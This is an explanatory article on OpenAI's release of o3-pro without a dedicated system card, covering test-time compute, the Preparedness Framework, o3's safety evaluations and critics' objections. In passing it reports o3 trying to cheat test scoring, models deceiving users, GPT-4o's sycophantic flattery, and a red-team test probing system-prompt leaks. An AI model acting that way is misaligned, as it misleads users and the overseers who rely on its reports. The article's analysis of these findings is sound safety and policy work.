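# OpenAI's June 2025 release of o3-pro without its own system card

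## The release of o3-pro and the safety documents it pointed to

OpenAI, the American company that makes the ChatGPT chatbot, released the AI model o3-pro on 10 June 2025. The model is a version of o3, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, but it uses more computation on each answer. It replaced the older o1-pro for subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro and Team plans immediately, and Enterprise and Edu customers were to get it a week later. Developers could use it through OpenAI's API, which lets other software call the company's models, for $20 per million tokens of input and $80 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one).

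AI companies often publish a system card with a new model, describing their safety tests, findings and safeguards. OpenAI published none for o3-pro. It addressed safety in a single sentence of its *Model Release Notes*, which said that because o3-pro "uses the same underlying model as o3", "full safety details can be ...". Critics objected that a more capable product needed either its own assessment or a stated reason for not having one. How adequately the o3 system card covers o3-pro depends on what o3-pro adds to o3 and on what OpenAI had tested in April.

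### What a pro version is

OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, which means it writes a long internal chain of thought before it replies. OpenAI trains it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for good results so that it learns to try different strategies and catch its own mistakes. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that make up the network. The term "underlying model" refers to these weights.

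A company can get better answers from a model without changing its weights by letting it use more computation on each question, which is called test-time compute. The extra computation can go into one longer chain of thought, or into several chains that run on the same question at once, after which the system combines them or chooses among them (parallel test-time compute). Two products can therefore share an underlying model and still perform quite differently.

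"Pro" is OpenAI's label for a model that it runs with more test-time compute. OpenAI's developer page *o3-pro* describes the product as a "version of o3 with more compute for better responses", and its *o1-pro* page uses the same wording with the name changed. OpenAI disclosed very little else about the mechanism. The best clue came two months later, in a table in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that matches each new model with its predecessor. The table lists o3-pro as the predecessor of gpt-5-thinking-pro, which OpenAI explained is gpt-5-thinking in a setting that uses parallel test-time compute. OpenAI (2026) described a later product, GPT-5.5 Pro, in the same terms.

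o3-pro probably also ran several chains of thought in parallel, but this is an inference. A table of successors matches products by their place in the line-up, which need not mean they use the same method, and OpenAI's statement that o3-pro thinks longer would also fit a single, much longer chain. The price is weak evidence for the parallel method. o3-pro cost ten times as much per token as o3, which would make sense if each billed token stood for several that the customer never saw, but prices reflect other things too. The delay is also inconclusive. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reports in *22 posts tagged “o3”* that he waited 124 seconds for o3-pro to produce one simple drawing, but OpenAI attributed part of the product's delay to its use of tools such as web search.

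The claim about the shared model has a little more support. On launch day OpenAI also cut the price of o3 by 80 percent, from $10 and $40 per million tokens to $2 and $8, which could have meant that it had swapped in a cheaper, compressed model. Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, denied this in a comment that Willison reproduced. He wrote that the weights were the same as before the price cut and that OpenAI would release a changed model under a new name. Sanders was speaking only of o3, so the main evidence for o3-pro is still the sentence in the release notes.

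### What OpenAI claimed for the product

OpenAI presented o3-pro as a clear improvement over o3. Its human reviewers preferred o3-pro's answers in every category they tested, though not overwhelmingly, and rated them higher for clarity, comprehensiveness, instruction-following and accuracy. *OpenAI Releases o3-pro, an Upgrade to Its ‘Most Intelligent Model’* (Johnivan, 2025) reports from the launch chart that reviewers preferred o3-pro for 64 percent of all queries, ranging from 62.7 percent in computer programming to 66.7 percent in personal writing.

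The company also reported academic tests, scored in two ways. The ordinary score is for a first attempt. For the "4/4 reliability" score the model attempts each question four times, and the question counts only if all four answers are correct. Johnivan listed these results:

| Test | Scoring | o3-pro | o3 | o1-pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | First attempt | 93% | 90% | 86% |
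| | 4/4 reliability | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | First attempt | 84% | 81% | 79% |
| | 4/4 reliability | 76% | 67% | 74% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, a rating) | First attempt | 2748 | 2517 | 1707 |
| | 4/4 reliability | 2301 | 2011 | 1423 |

An article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *More Reasoning for Harder Problems*, has 85 percent instead of 84 for o3-pro's first-attempt science score.

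In mathematics and science, most of the gain is in consistency. On the mathematics test o3 lost ten percentage points when it had to be right four times running, and o3-pro lost three. On the science test the losses were fourteen points and eight. Parallel chains would produce a pattern like this. Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly nine times in ten. Its chance of four correct answers in a row is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. Now let it run three independent chains each time and give the majority answer. The chance that at least two of the three are right is 3(0.9)² − 2(0.9)³, about 97 percent, and the chance of four correct answers in a row rises to 89 percent. The weights have not changed at all. (A longer single chain could steady the answers as well, so the scores do not reveal which method OpenAI used.)

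OpenAI's launch chart compared o3-pro with o3 at medium reasoning effort, but o3 can also run at high effort. Some of the difference may therefore come from the effort setting, which customers could already raise on o3.

### The rules behind the o3 system card

The document OpenAI referred readers to came out on 16 April 2025, one day after the company revised the rules that governed much of the testing in it. Those rules, the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), set out how the company tests models for severe risks and decides what safeguards a release needs. A harm counts as severe only if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

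The framework has three tracked categories, each with a High threshold. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it meaningfully helps people with only a basic technical background create known biological or chemical threats. It reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches High in AI self-improvement if its effect equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical, the level above High, needs safeguards even during development.

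Two provisions of the framework are relevant to a product like o3-pro. First, the tests should approximate everything a determined attacker could get out of the model, "including by using the highest-capability tier of system settings". Second, the framework covers both new models and significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, if the change means that the earlier report on the model's capabilities no longer reasonably applies. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, decides unclear cases. OpenAI also promised to publish its test results for "major deployments", a term the framework does not define.

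### What OpenAI had tested in April

OpenAI's (2025) system card covers o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini. Its first half reports everyday safety tests. On a set of difficult harmful requests, o3 avoided unsafe output 92 percent of the time, the same as the older o1. It scored 97 percent on StrongReject, an academic test of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's refusals). But in a test with questions about people, o3 made up answers more often than o1, at 33 percent compared with 16 percent.

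Outside groups also tested the models. METR, a research nonprofit, tested earlier versions saved during training and estimated that o3 had a 50 percent chance of completing software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. It also detected o3 trying to cheat the scoring in roughly 1 percent of attempts. Pattern Labs, a security company, found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy hacking challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, found that both models sometimes deceived their users, but thought this was unlikely to lead to catastrophic harm.

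For the Preparedness tests OpenAI used intermediate checkpoints, the launch candidates and "helpful-only" variants, which it had trained to answer even unsafe requests so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. OpenAI reported these main results for o3:

| Category | Test | Stated attempts and settings | Result for o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Long questions on making a biological threat | Helpful-only and launch versions | Helpful-only version above 20% at every stage; launch version refused all operational planning |
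| Biology | 350 virology troubleshooting questions | Multiple choice | Above the human average of 40% |
| Biology | 108 laboratory protocol questions | With and without web browsing | Below the expert consensus of 54% |
| Biology | Tacit knowledge questions | Multiple choice, with and without browsing | Below the expert consensus of 80% |
| Cybersecurity | Over 100 hacking challenges | Best of 12 attempts, no browsing | 89% at high-school level, 68% at college level, 59% at professional level |
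| Cybersecurity | Two simulated network attacks | Best of 12 attempts, unaided or with hints | Neither solved without ready-made solution code |
| Self-improvement | SWE-bench Verified, 477 software repairs | Average of four single attempts | 71% (helpful-only version) |
| Self-improvement | Code changes by OpenAI staff | No browsing | 44% |
| Self-improvement | PaperBench, replication of research papers | One attempt, high reasoning effort, no browsing | 18% |

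Based on these results, the Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither o3 nor o4-mini reached the High threshold in any of the three categories. The models were closest to the threshold in biology, where a modest gain from extra computation would matter most. OpenAI wrote that several biology tests showed its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, and that it expected them to cross the threshold in the near future. In self-improvement, it judged the models poor at open-ended research work.

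OpenAI did not mention o3-pro in the card or describe a test in which o3 merged several chains of thought into one answer. It specified "high reasoning effort" for PaperBench and for a test using freelance programming jobs, but that is the top setting of ordinary o3. For the biological tests, it did not state the effort level or the number of attempts.

The hacking tests come closest to a pro-like setting. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeded. This is in one way more generous than parallel test-time compute, because finding the hidden text in a challenge confirms which attempt worked, while a product that runs parallel chains has to pick an answer without that confirmation. If o3-pro only made twelve complete attempts at a challenge and selected one, it should not beat o3's score. But a hacking task has many steps, and a pro version could spend extra computation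 on each of them. It might then get past a step where twelve ordinary attempts may all fail. The twelve-attempt scores are therefore useful evidence about o3-pro's hacking ability, but o3-pro could score higher. The card has nothing comparable for biology.

OpenAI warned that its evaluations "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities" and listed "longer rollouts", meaning longer runs of the model on a task, among the things that could bring out more. Eight weeks later it began selling o3-pro, which offers something at least close to that.

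The card also describes safeguards separate from the model's weights. The main one was a reasoning model that monitored answers and could block those on biological and chemical risks. In a simulation on 309 conversations that human testers had flagged as unsafe, it missed four. Because this monitor is part of the product rather than the underlying model, sharing that model does not by itself guarantee that o3-pro had the monitor too. It very probably did, but OpenAI did not say so in its release notes.

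OpenAI's web copy of the card wrongly gives its publication date as 1 March 2024; the original document and its landing page (OpenAI, 2025) both give 16 April 2025. Since launching o3-pro, OpenAI has updated the web copy with new results for the freelance programming test in July 2025 and a section on monitoring o3's chain of thought in April 2026. It has also linked the landing page to addenda for Codex and Operator, two other products that use o3 or a variant of it. It has added nothing about o3-pro to either page.

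## The arguments over whether the o3 system card was enough

OpenAI's only stated reason for relying on the o3 card was that o3-pro uses the same underlying model. It did not explain why that made the o3 card sufficient. The fullest version of the argument came from outside the company nine months later, on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. Parv Mahajan and a co-author (2026) had complained there about a later product, GPT-5.4 Pro, in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*. A commenter replied by guessing at OpenAI's reasoning and cited the o3-pro release notes in support.

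### The same-model argument and its premise

This commenter describes a pro version as the ordinary model plus scaffolding, which is software around the model that collects several chains of thought and picks the best one. Anyone with API access can write scaffolding, including people who want to do harm. So before releasing a model, a company already has to ask whether it would be safe if someone built the most dangerous system they could around it. If it would, OpenAI's own scaffolding cannot make it unsafe.

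The argument has some practical force, because users could build a rough copy of o3-pro themselves by asking o3 the same question many times and having a model choose the best answer. After the price cut on launch day, one o3-pro answer cost about as much as ten o3 answers of the same length. In *o3 Turns Pro*, a survey of early reactions for his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) quotes one user who thought that twenty o3 prompts beat o3-pro except on some very advanced problems. If the copy is about as good as the original, withholding o3-pro would have protected nobody, because a terrorist or hacker could have got the same help from o3 since April with a little more effort.

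The copy is not exact because OpenAI's API does not reveal o3's chain of thought. An outsider's software has to choose among finished answers, while OpenAI's can presumably compare the reasoning behind them. The commenter conceded this and suggested asking o3 to add a summary of its reasoning to every answer, which would probably reduce the difference.

A bigger difficulty is that the argument depends entirely on the original tests. OpenAI could know that o3 was safe under any scaffolding only if its April tests drew out at least as much capability as o3-pro later offered. Testers use prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training to bring out the most a model can do, which they call elicitation. Suppose, simplifying a great deal, that capability in some dangerous field is a single number. Let T be the most that the April tests got out of o3, P what o3-pro can do, and H the High threshold.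 OpenAI concluded that T was below H. If P is no greater than T, then P is also below H, and the o3 card covers o3-pro. If P is greater than T, the conclusion can still hold only if the gain from extra computation (P − T) is smaller than the remaining distance to the threshold (H − T).

o3 looks fairly far from the threshold in cybersecurity and self-improvement, since it failed both simulated network attacks and did poorly on open-ended research. The case for relying on o3's system card is weakest in biology, where o3 was already close to the threshold and OpenAI's tests, which it described in little detail, may have missed some of what the model could do.

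OpenAI could answer that its Safety Advisory Group had already allowed for this. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound and commits to accounting for that uncertainty in its assessments, so perhaps the group left enough margin below the threshold for a product like o3-pro. But OpenAI did not publish the size of any such margin. It also promised to watch for better elicitation techniques and to reassess its tests when needed, and a pro version is arguably one such technique, built by OpenAI itself. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion thought testers should measure the whole system, since it matters little "what a badly run model can do".

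### What OpenAI's own rules required

When OpenAI announced the April rules in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised clearer guidance on how it evaluates, governs and discloses. That guidance is still hard to apply to o3-pro.

The framework covers any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risk. A Safeguards Report describes OpenAI's protections for a model that reaches High, and OpenAI had not needed to write one for o3 because o3 had not reached High. So whether the framework covered o3-pro depended on whether o3-pro had a plausible chance of reaching High in at least one category. It seems to have had one in biology, because o3 was already close to High, o3-pro scored somewhat better on science questions, and a "plausible chance" is a low bar.

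OpenAI also gave four examples of deployments that the framework covers, and o3-pro fits none of them neatly:

| Example in the framework | Does o3-pro fit? |
|---|---|
| Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally | Yes, if o3-pro counts as a model of its own; no, if it is just o3 on another setting |
| An agentic system that substantially raises the capability frontier | Probably not, since o3 already had the same main tools |
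| A significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as major new features, that makes the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable | Only if extra computation makes the o3 results out of date, which is the point in dispute |
| An incremental update or distilled model with an unexpectedly significant gain in capability | Arguable |

There is some evidence for the first and last rows. An index of many benchmarks compiled by the research group Epoch AI ranks o3-pro first among the 121 models it tracked at the time of the release, though only narrowly ahead of o3. As for an unexpected gain, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a launch post quoted by Mowshowitz that he "didnt believe the win rates relative to o3" when he first saw them. But those win rates measured which answers reviewers preferred, and a clearer or better organised answer is not necessarily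 more dangerous.

A footnote in the framework supports OpenAI's position. It ordinarily exempts a model from additional safety measures if OpenAI distilled, fine-tuned or compressed it from one below the High threshold, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. o3-pro was not made in any of these ways, but the same presumption could reasonably extend to it. However, a pro version is meant to be more capable, whereas compression usually reduces capability. The rule that tests should use the most capable settings also favours the critics, because o3-pro was the highest tier on sale after 10 June.

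In its framework, OpenAI promised to publish its test results, the scope of its testing and its reasons for deploying for "major deployments", but it made no such promise for other releases. It also promised to document internally the reports that its Safety Advisory Group receives and the group's decisions, and it allows employees to ask for a summary. If OpenAI did not regard the o3-pro launch as major, it could have assessed the model, recorded its conclusion and published nothing without breaking the letter of the framework, but outsiders cannot tell whether this happened.

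### What the critics asked for

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, was a public critic of the company by 2025. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports his complaint that March about OpenAI's account of its 2019 GPT-2 launch. Mowshowitz quotes his response to the o3-pro release. Brundage thought OpenAI's sentence about "full safety details" seemed false, since the company did not appear to have added even the information from its launch thread to the card. He argued that the point of the term "system card" is that "the model isn't the only thing ...".

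OpenAI's own results for o3 support him, because they show that a model's surroundings can affect what it does. In the April card, OpenAI reported that web browsing gave the launch candidate a 7 percent uplift on questions about the tacit knowledge involved in making biological threats. On the questions about laboratory protocols, the only version of o3 to beat the median expert's score of 42 percent was a helpful-only one with browsing. A defender of OpenAI could reply that o3-pro came with no new tools. It had the same web search, file analysis and Python as o3, and it lacked image generation. The main addition was computation, so the argument depends on how much that adds to the model's capabilities.

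Brundage thought that if OpenAI had skipped a full Preparedness assessment, perhaps because the results were not very different and other launches were coming, it "should just say that". Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI could do without a new card as long as it explained why, and listed three explanations it might have given.

OpenAI could have argued that its April tests had already covered o3 running with much more compute, and so had in effect tested o3-pro. The same-model argument depends on this premise, which the o3 system card partly supports for hacking but not for biology. Mowshowitz thought that tests should cover a model at higher compute anyway.

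OpenAI might instead have said that its Preparedness team had tested o3-pro and found no appreciable difference from o3 in the abilities that matter. This would have been the best evidence, because it involves no inference from one version to another. Mowshowitz guessed that something like this had happened, though he offered no particular evidence. He still wanted the numbers, which were presumably different for o3-pro. OpenAI reports its Preparedness findings largely as charts of test results, and he wrote, "I want o3-pro on those charts." His guess may have been too generous, given that OpenAI later justified leaving out most tests of o3-pro's successor by calling the ordinary version's results "strong proxies".

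The remaining explanation was that o3-pro did not count as a release because it was available only to people paying $200 a month. Mowshowitz did not accept this as a justification, but included it because it would have been consistent with OpenAI's earlier decisions. He had already objected to its handling of o1 and o1-pro in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. The explanation would have shown nothing about the product's risks. It would also have been inaccurate, since OpenAI opened o3-pro to Team subscribers and API developers on the first day. A high price is not much of a safeguard either. OpenAI's framework does recognise restricted access as a protection, but its examples are measures such as identity checks and established relationships with trusted customers.

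Brundage's suggestion that OpenAI had better uses for its time is believable, but a company of its size could easily have afforded to repeat a few of the biological tests. OpenAI had built automated capability tests partly because it was releasing models more often, and it already had a helpful-only version of o3 that it could presumably have run with more computation. Mahajan later spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro, having meant to use the cheaper version. The long hacking exercises would have cost more, especially as o3-pro could take over fifteen minutes to answer one question.

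Neither man claimed that o3-pro was dangerous or called on OpenAI to withdraw it. In the remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Brundage suspected that o3-pro was at the same Preparedness level as o3, and wrote that he would not be "super concerned" if models were never going to become more capable than this. He objected because OpenAI would launch more models, and he thought lax processes, corner-cutting and groupthink become more dangerous as models improve.

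The o3-pro release alone cannot show whether OpenAI is forming a bad habit. OpenAI could reasonably argue that it can be less strict with models below the High threshold and will be stricter with those above it. But it learns which side of the threshold a model is on by testing it. If it gets used to assuming that stronger versions are still below the threshold, it may assume the same about the version that crosses it. In June 2025 OpenAI expected a model to cross the threshold soon, and until then the critics wanted only a sentence or two of explanation.

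### The "small launch" remark and the o4-mini rollback

Brundage ended by reminding OpenAI of its statement that there is no such thing as a small launch. OpenAI had written this in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, five weeks before the o3-pro release. In late April an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, had made it flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days later.

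OpenAI listed "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch" among its lessons and promised to try to communicate even subtle changes that could meaningfully affect how people interact with ChatGPT. That promise did not include repeating safety tests. In the same post, OpenAI wrote that it describes its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches", which implies that other launches may not get one.

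The quotation therefore supports Brundage's request for an explanation more than it would support a demand for a full new card. OpenAI announced o3-pro openly. It also listed the product's known limitations, as it had promised in May to do for incremental updates, but these were only missing or disabled features such as image generation and temporary chats. If OpenAI's defence is that the launch was too small to need a card, that is hard to reconcile with its president, Greg Brockman, calling o3-pro "much stronger than o3".

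Another small change went wrong four days before the o3-pro launch. On 6 June OpenAI withdrew a new snapshot, or saved version, of o4-mini, the smaller model that shares a system card with o3. It had deployed the snapshot less than a week earlier to improve the length of the model's responses, but its automated monitoring then detected a rise in content flags, which mark material that may break its rules. OpenAI recorded the withdrawal in its release notes but had not recorded the deployment there, although it had promised a month earlier to announce even subtle updates.

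The o4-mini case shows that a change with a harmless purpose can affect safety in ways that OpenAI does not catch before release. The parallel with o3-pro is only partial, because the o4-mini snapshot was a new version of the model, while OpenAI presented o3-pro as the same model as o3. New weights can change almost any aspect of a model's behaviour, including how often it refuses requests. Extra computation on the same weights probably has fewer ways to go wrong, although software that selects the most helpful of several answers might pass over a refusal. The episode also counts a little in OpenAI's favour, since similar monitoring could have caught a widespread problem with o3-pro within days. Monitoring would help less against a rare, serious attempt at misuse, because a single success could be enough to cause harm.

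### How far the criticism spread

Few people seem to have noticed the complaint. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches o3-pro AI model offering increased reliability and tool use* concentrated on the product's reliability, tools and slowness, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3-pro may be too smart for small talk* on prices and missing features. Even specialists missed it. When Mahajan and his co-author wrote about GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, they believed nobody had raised the issue before. The LessWrong commenter then quoted OpenAI's release note for o3-pro. Mahajan and his co-author replied with thanks, cited what Brundage and Mowshowitz had written in 2025, and apologised for not having searched harder. They also added a correction to the post, acknowledging that the problem went back at least to o3-pro.

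OpenAI does not appear to have answered either critic in public. Its staff did respond to other doubts about the launch that week. For example, Ted Sanders's comment on o3's weights, which Willison reproduced, addressed a rumour that customers were getting a worse model for their money.

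## Whether extra computing time changes safety test results

Suppose a model solves a task in 20 percent of its attempts. If it makes eight independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.8⁸, or 17 percent, so at least one succeeds 83 percent of the time. But a pro version has to give the user a single answer, so its software must also pick the right one. If the software picks a correct answer 70 percent of the times that one is present, the system scores about 58 percent, almost triple the original score with the same weights.

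The gain disappears if the software chooses no better than chance, because a random pick from the eight answers is right 20 percent of the time, the same as a single attempt. A majority vote can even lower accuracy on a task this hard. In a vote among three chains, if the wrong ones all give the same answer, the right answer wins only when at least two chains reach it, which happens about 10 percent of the time.

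The attempts also have to be independent. A model that always solves one task in five and never solves the other four averages 20 percent too, but eight attempts would not raise its score. Real models fall between these two cases. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that GPT-5.5 solved 66.7 percent of expert-level hacking tasks in one attempt and 90.5 percent in five. If the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have solved 99.6 percent in five. The margins of error are wide, but GPT-5.5 seems to have failed a few tasks on every attempt.

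### Independent tests of o3-pro

Outside testers found a smaller and less regular difference between o3 and o3-pro than OpenAI's launch figures suggested. Epoch AI gives both models a score of 147 on its index, with o3-pro two places ahead in the ranking. On individual tests the difference goes both ways:

| Test | What it involves | o3 | o3-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Abstract visual puzzles | 61% | 59% |
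| ARC-AGI-2 | Harder visual puzzles | 6.5% | 4.9% |
| Fiction.liveBench | Understanding long stories | 89% | 97% |
| Aider Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 81% | 85% |
| WeirdML | Unusual machine-learning tasks | 52% | 58% |
| Word Connections | Word puzzles | 79.5% | 87.3% |

The ARC-AGI-2 scores come from ARC Prize, which runs the ARC puzzles. The word puzzle scores come from the benchmark maker Lech Mazur, and the others from Epoch AI. Differences of two points on the visual puzzles could easily be chance, but o3-pro did not do better on them, even though it cost ARC Prize $7.55 per ARC-AGI-2 task, compared with $0.83 for o3.

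o3-pro showed no overall gain on LiveBench, another set of tests. Bindu Reddy, who announced the result, said that o3-pro was not very good at using tools and scored far below o3 on agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming job step by step. Mazur also found very little improvement on a test for made-up answers.

These results don't contradict OpenAI's finding that reviewers preferred o3-pro, because a reviewer can prefer the clearer of two correct answers, while most benchmarks score both the same. The effort setting may also matter, since ARC Prize ran both models at high effort and OpenAI's launch chart showed o3 at medium.

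A later test suggests that a pro version can offer a gain that a higher effort setting does not. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) compares six settings of GPT-5.5 on questions about office documents. Among the ordinary settings, roughly doubling the computation raised accuracy by less than a percentage point. The two pro settings scored 61.55 and 63.09 percent. The higher score was about three points above that of the best ordinary setting, though the margins of error overlapped. This gain was small, and the pro settings took much longer to answer.

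None of these tests measures a dangerous ability. The agentic coding result is some reason to doubt that o3-pro was better at hacking than o3, since hacking also takes many steps with tools. The gains on stories and word puzzles are more relevant to biology, where OpenAI mostly tested o3 with questions that need one carefully considered answer.

Nobody appears to have published a test of o3-pro's dangerous capabilities. The nearest thing to a safety test is *OpenAI o3-pro vs. GPT-4o* (2025) by SplxAI, a company that sells automated security testing. SplxAI set up both models as an insurance adviser with strict instructions, such as never to reveal its internal rules or give discounts above 10 percent, and simulated thousands of conversations with ordinary and hostile users. o3-pro failed four times as many test cases as GPT-4o and cost fourteen times as much. The comparison is weak evidence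 about the effect of extra computing time, because GPT-4o is a different model and SplxAI did not test o3. The failures also concerned an insurance company's rules rather than the severe harms in the Preparedness Framework.

### What OpenAI measured on later pro versions

When OpenAI released GPT-5, two months after o3-pro, it tested the biological capabilities of gpt-5-thinking-pro. For other safety evaluations, it treated gpt-5-thinking's results as a proxy. OpenAI said it tested biology separately because parallel test-time compute "can further increase performance on some evaluations" and gpt-5-thinking was near the High threshold in biology.

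OpenAI charted the pro version's scores but did not discuss them in the text. Its comments on the charts suggest the gain was small. It named ordinary o3 as the best model on the tacit knowledge questions, and gpt-5-thinking as the best on a new test about errors in unpublished laboratory protocols. If those comments cover every version OpenAI tested, the extra computation did not produce the top score on either test.

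The numbers for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, allow a more direct comparison. OpenAI reported these biology results:

| Test | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI's yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | Below 80% | Below 80% | 81.67% | 80%, the expert consensus score |
| General biochemistry | 30.97% | 32.32% | 39.26% | A jump of 30% between models |
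| Predicting which proteins bind | 3.46% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 50% |
| DNA sequence design | 12.82% | 13.82% | 16.5% | 80% |

In biochemistry, replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 added 1.35 percentage points to the score, and running GPT-5.5 as a pro version, with extra computation, added another 6.94, about five times as much. The total rise was far below the 30 percent that OpenAI had decided would need further investigation. OpenAI also cautions that the test covers general knowledge that correlates with biological risk but does not directly contribute to it.

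On the protein test, by contrast, extra computation could not help. GPT-5.5 almost never got the answer right, so the pro version had practically no correct answers to choose from.

The tacit knowledge result is the clearest example of a misleading proxy. GPT-5.5 scored below the expert consensus, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored slightly above it. Using the first score as a stand-in for the second would have made no practical difference, because OpenAI already treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology and had the stronger safeguards in place. Beating the expert score also doesn't make a model High, which depends on how much it would help a novice. But an error of the same size could matter for a model just below the threshold, if OpenAI used the score to decide whether the model needed those safeguards.

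There is less to compare in cybersecurity. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro did slightly better than earlier models on CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can find and exploit flaws in web applications. It did not run its capture-the-flag challenges on the pro version because GPT-5.5 had already reached the top of the scale. That is a good reason to skip a test, since OpenAI would have learned nothing new from a higher score.

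Mahajan's accidental test of GPT-5.2 Pro, which came out between these two releases, used LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions. He and his co-author reported "quite a high uplift" over what they had expected from the ordinary version. On questions about scientific figures, GPT-5.2 Pro scored around 78 percent without tools, about the same as Anthropic's later Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. This is weaker evidence than OpenAI's own comparisons because they published no matching score for the ordinary GPT-5.2, and skill at reading figures is only loosely related to making a biological weapon.

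### How dangerous capabilities grow with computation

Pro versions are one way to use more computation, and researchers have studied the general effect of extra computation more thoroughly. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of twelve models, including o3, in software engineering, mathematics, medicine, cybersecurity and general expert knowledge. The models could use ten to a thousand times as many tokens as such tests usually allow, and could submit answers repeatedly. Scores rose substantially in cybersecurity, difficult mathematics and expert knowledge. Newer models reached higher scores at large token budgets, so tests with small fixed budgets may increasingly underestimate them.

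Parallel attempts helped most on questions that a model can answer without tools, and least on tasks where it has to work in a computer environment and keep track of its changes. If o3-pro did run parallel chains, it should therefore have gained more on biology questions, where o3 was closest to the High threshold, than on simulated hacking.

The study did not include a test of biological threats, so this is an extrapolation from medicine and general knowledge. In the hacking tests, the model also received automatic confirmation when it succeeded. Real hackers often get similar feedback because a break-in either works or fails, but someone asking o3-pro about a laboratory procedure has to trust the answer it selects.

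*Cyber-Zero* (2025) reports a similar pattern for much smaller models. Two versions of the open-weight model Qwen3 solved more hacking challenges with five attempts than with one. Citing earlier work in software engineering, the paper also notes that repeated attempts help only if they differ from each other and rest on sound reasoning.

The number of attempts has changed one of OpenAI's own safety results. ChatGPT agent, a product OpenAI released shortly before GPT-5, failed a simulated network attack in all sixteen attempts when OpenAI first tested it. In a later round of thirty attempts, it succeeded once. If its true success rate was one in thirty, it would fail all sixteen attempts 58 percent of the time. One success in thirty is not much of a threat, but this shows that a model reported as unable to solve a task sometimes just didn't solve it in the number of attempts allowed.

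In 2026, OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 with high test-time compute against widely used, well-protected software to check that it had not reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. In campaigns lasting several days, GPT-5.5 found promising flaws but did not produce a complete working attack.

### Tests of refusals

The results so far concern what a model can do. Many system card tests instead measure whether it refuses harmful requests, and extra computation won't necessarily shift those results in a particular direction.

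In April 2025, o3 gave unsafe answers to 8 percent of OpenAI's difficult harmful requests. If every attempt at every request carried the same 8 percent risk, eight attempts would include at least one unsafe answer 49 percent of the time. Software that always selected an answer over a refusal would therefore give users an unsafe answer 49 percent of the time. Selecting at random would leave the rate at 8 percent, and always selecting a refusal over an answer would bring it close to zero. OpenAI has not published how o3-pro selects its answers, but it had no reason to build software that favours unsafe ones. Longer reasoning may also reduce unsafe answers, since OpenAI trains these models to reason about its safety rules before they respond.

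o3's test results are a safer proxy for o3-pro's refusals than for its capabilities. Extra computation is meant to make a model more capable, not less willing to refuse. Being wrong about refusals would also give attackers less new help, because someone whom o3 refuses can ask again and will recognise a usable reply. But a novice who gets eight different answers from o3 to a difficult biology question usually cannot tell which is right. o3-pro could therefore offer help that repeated use of o3 does not, unless the novice has another model that can pick the right answer.

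Even for refusals, using o3's test results in place of o3-pro's relies on an assumption about software that outsiders cannot inspect. OpenAI grades its refusal tests automatically, so rerunning them on a pro version would take little staff time.

### Applying OpenAI's later reasons to o3-pro

OpenAI's two reasons for testing gpt-5-thinking-pro on biology applied equally to o3-pro. First, extra computation had improved o3-pro's scores in OpenAI's launch tests, including one on PhD-level science. Second, o3 was close to the High threshold in biology. OpenAI had called its models "on the cusp" in April, and it used the same phrase for gpt-5-thinking in August.

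Outside tests support the comparison between o3 and gpt-5-thinking. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to reduce biological risks, tested both models for OpenAI before the GPT-5 release. On its virology test, o3 scored 42.0 percent and gpt-5-thinking 41.4 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. Human experts scored about 22 percent. o3 scored slightly higher on human pathogens and molecular biology, and gpt-5-thinking on another general biology test. SecureBio also manually questioned helpful-only versions of both models and found them broadly similar.

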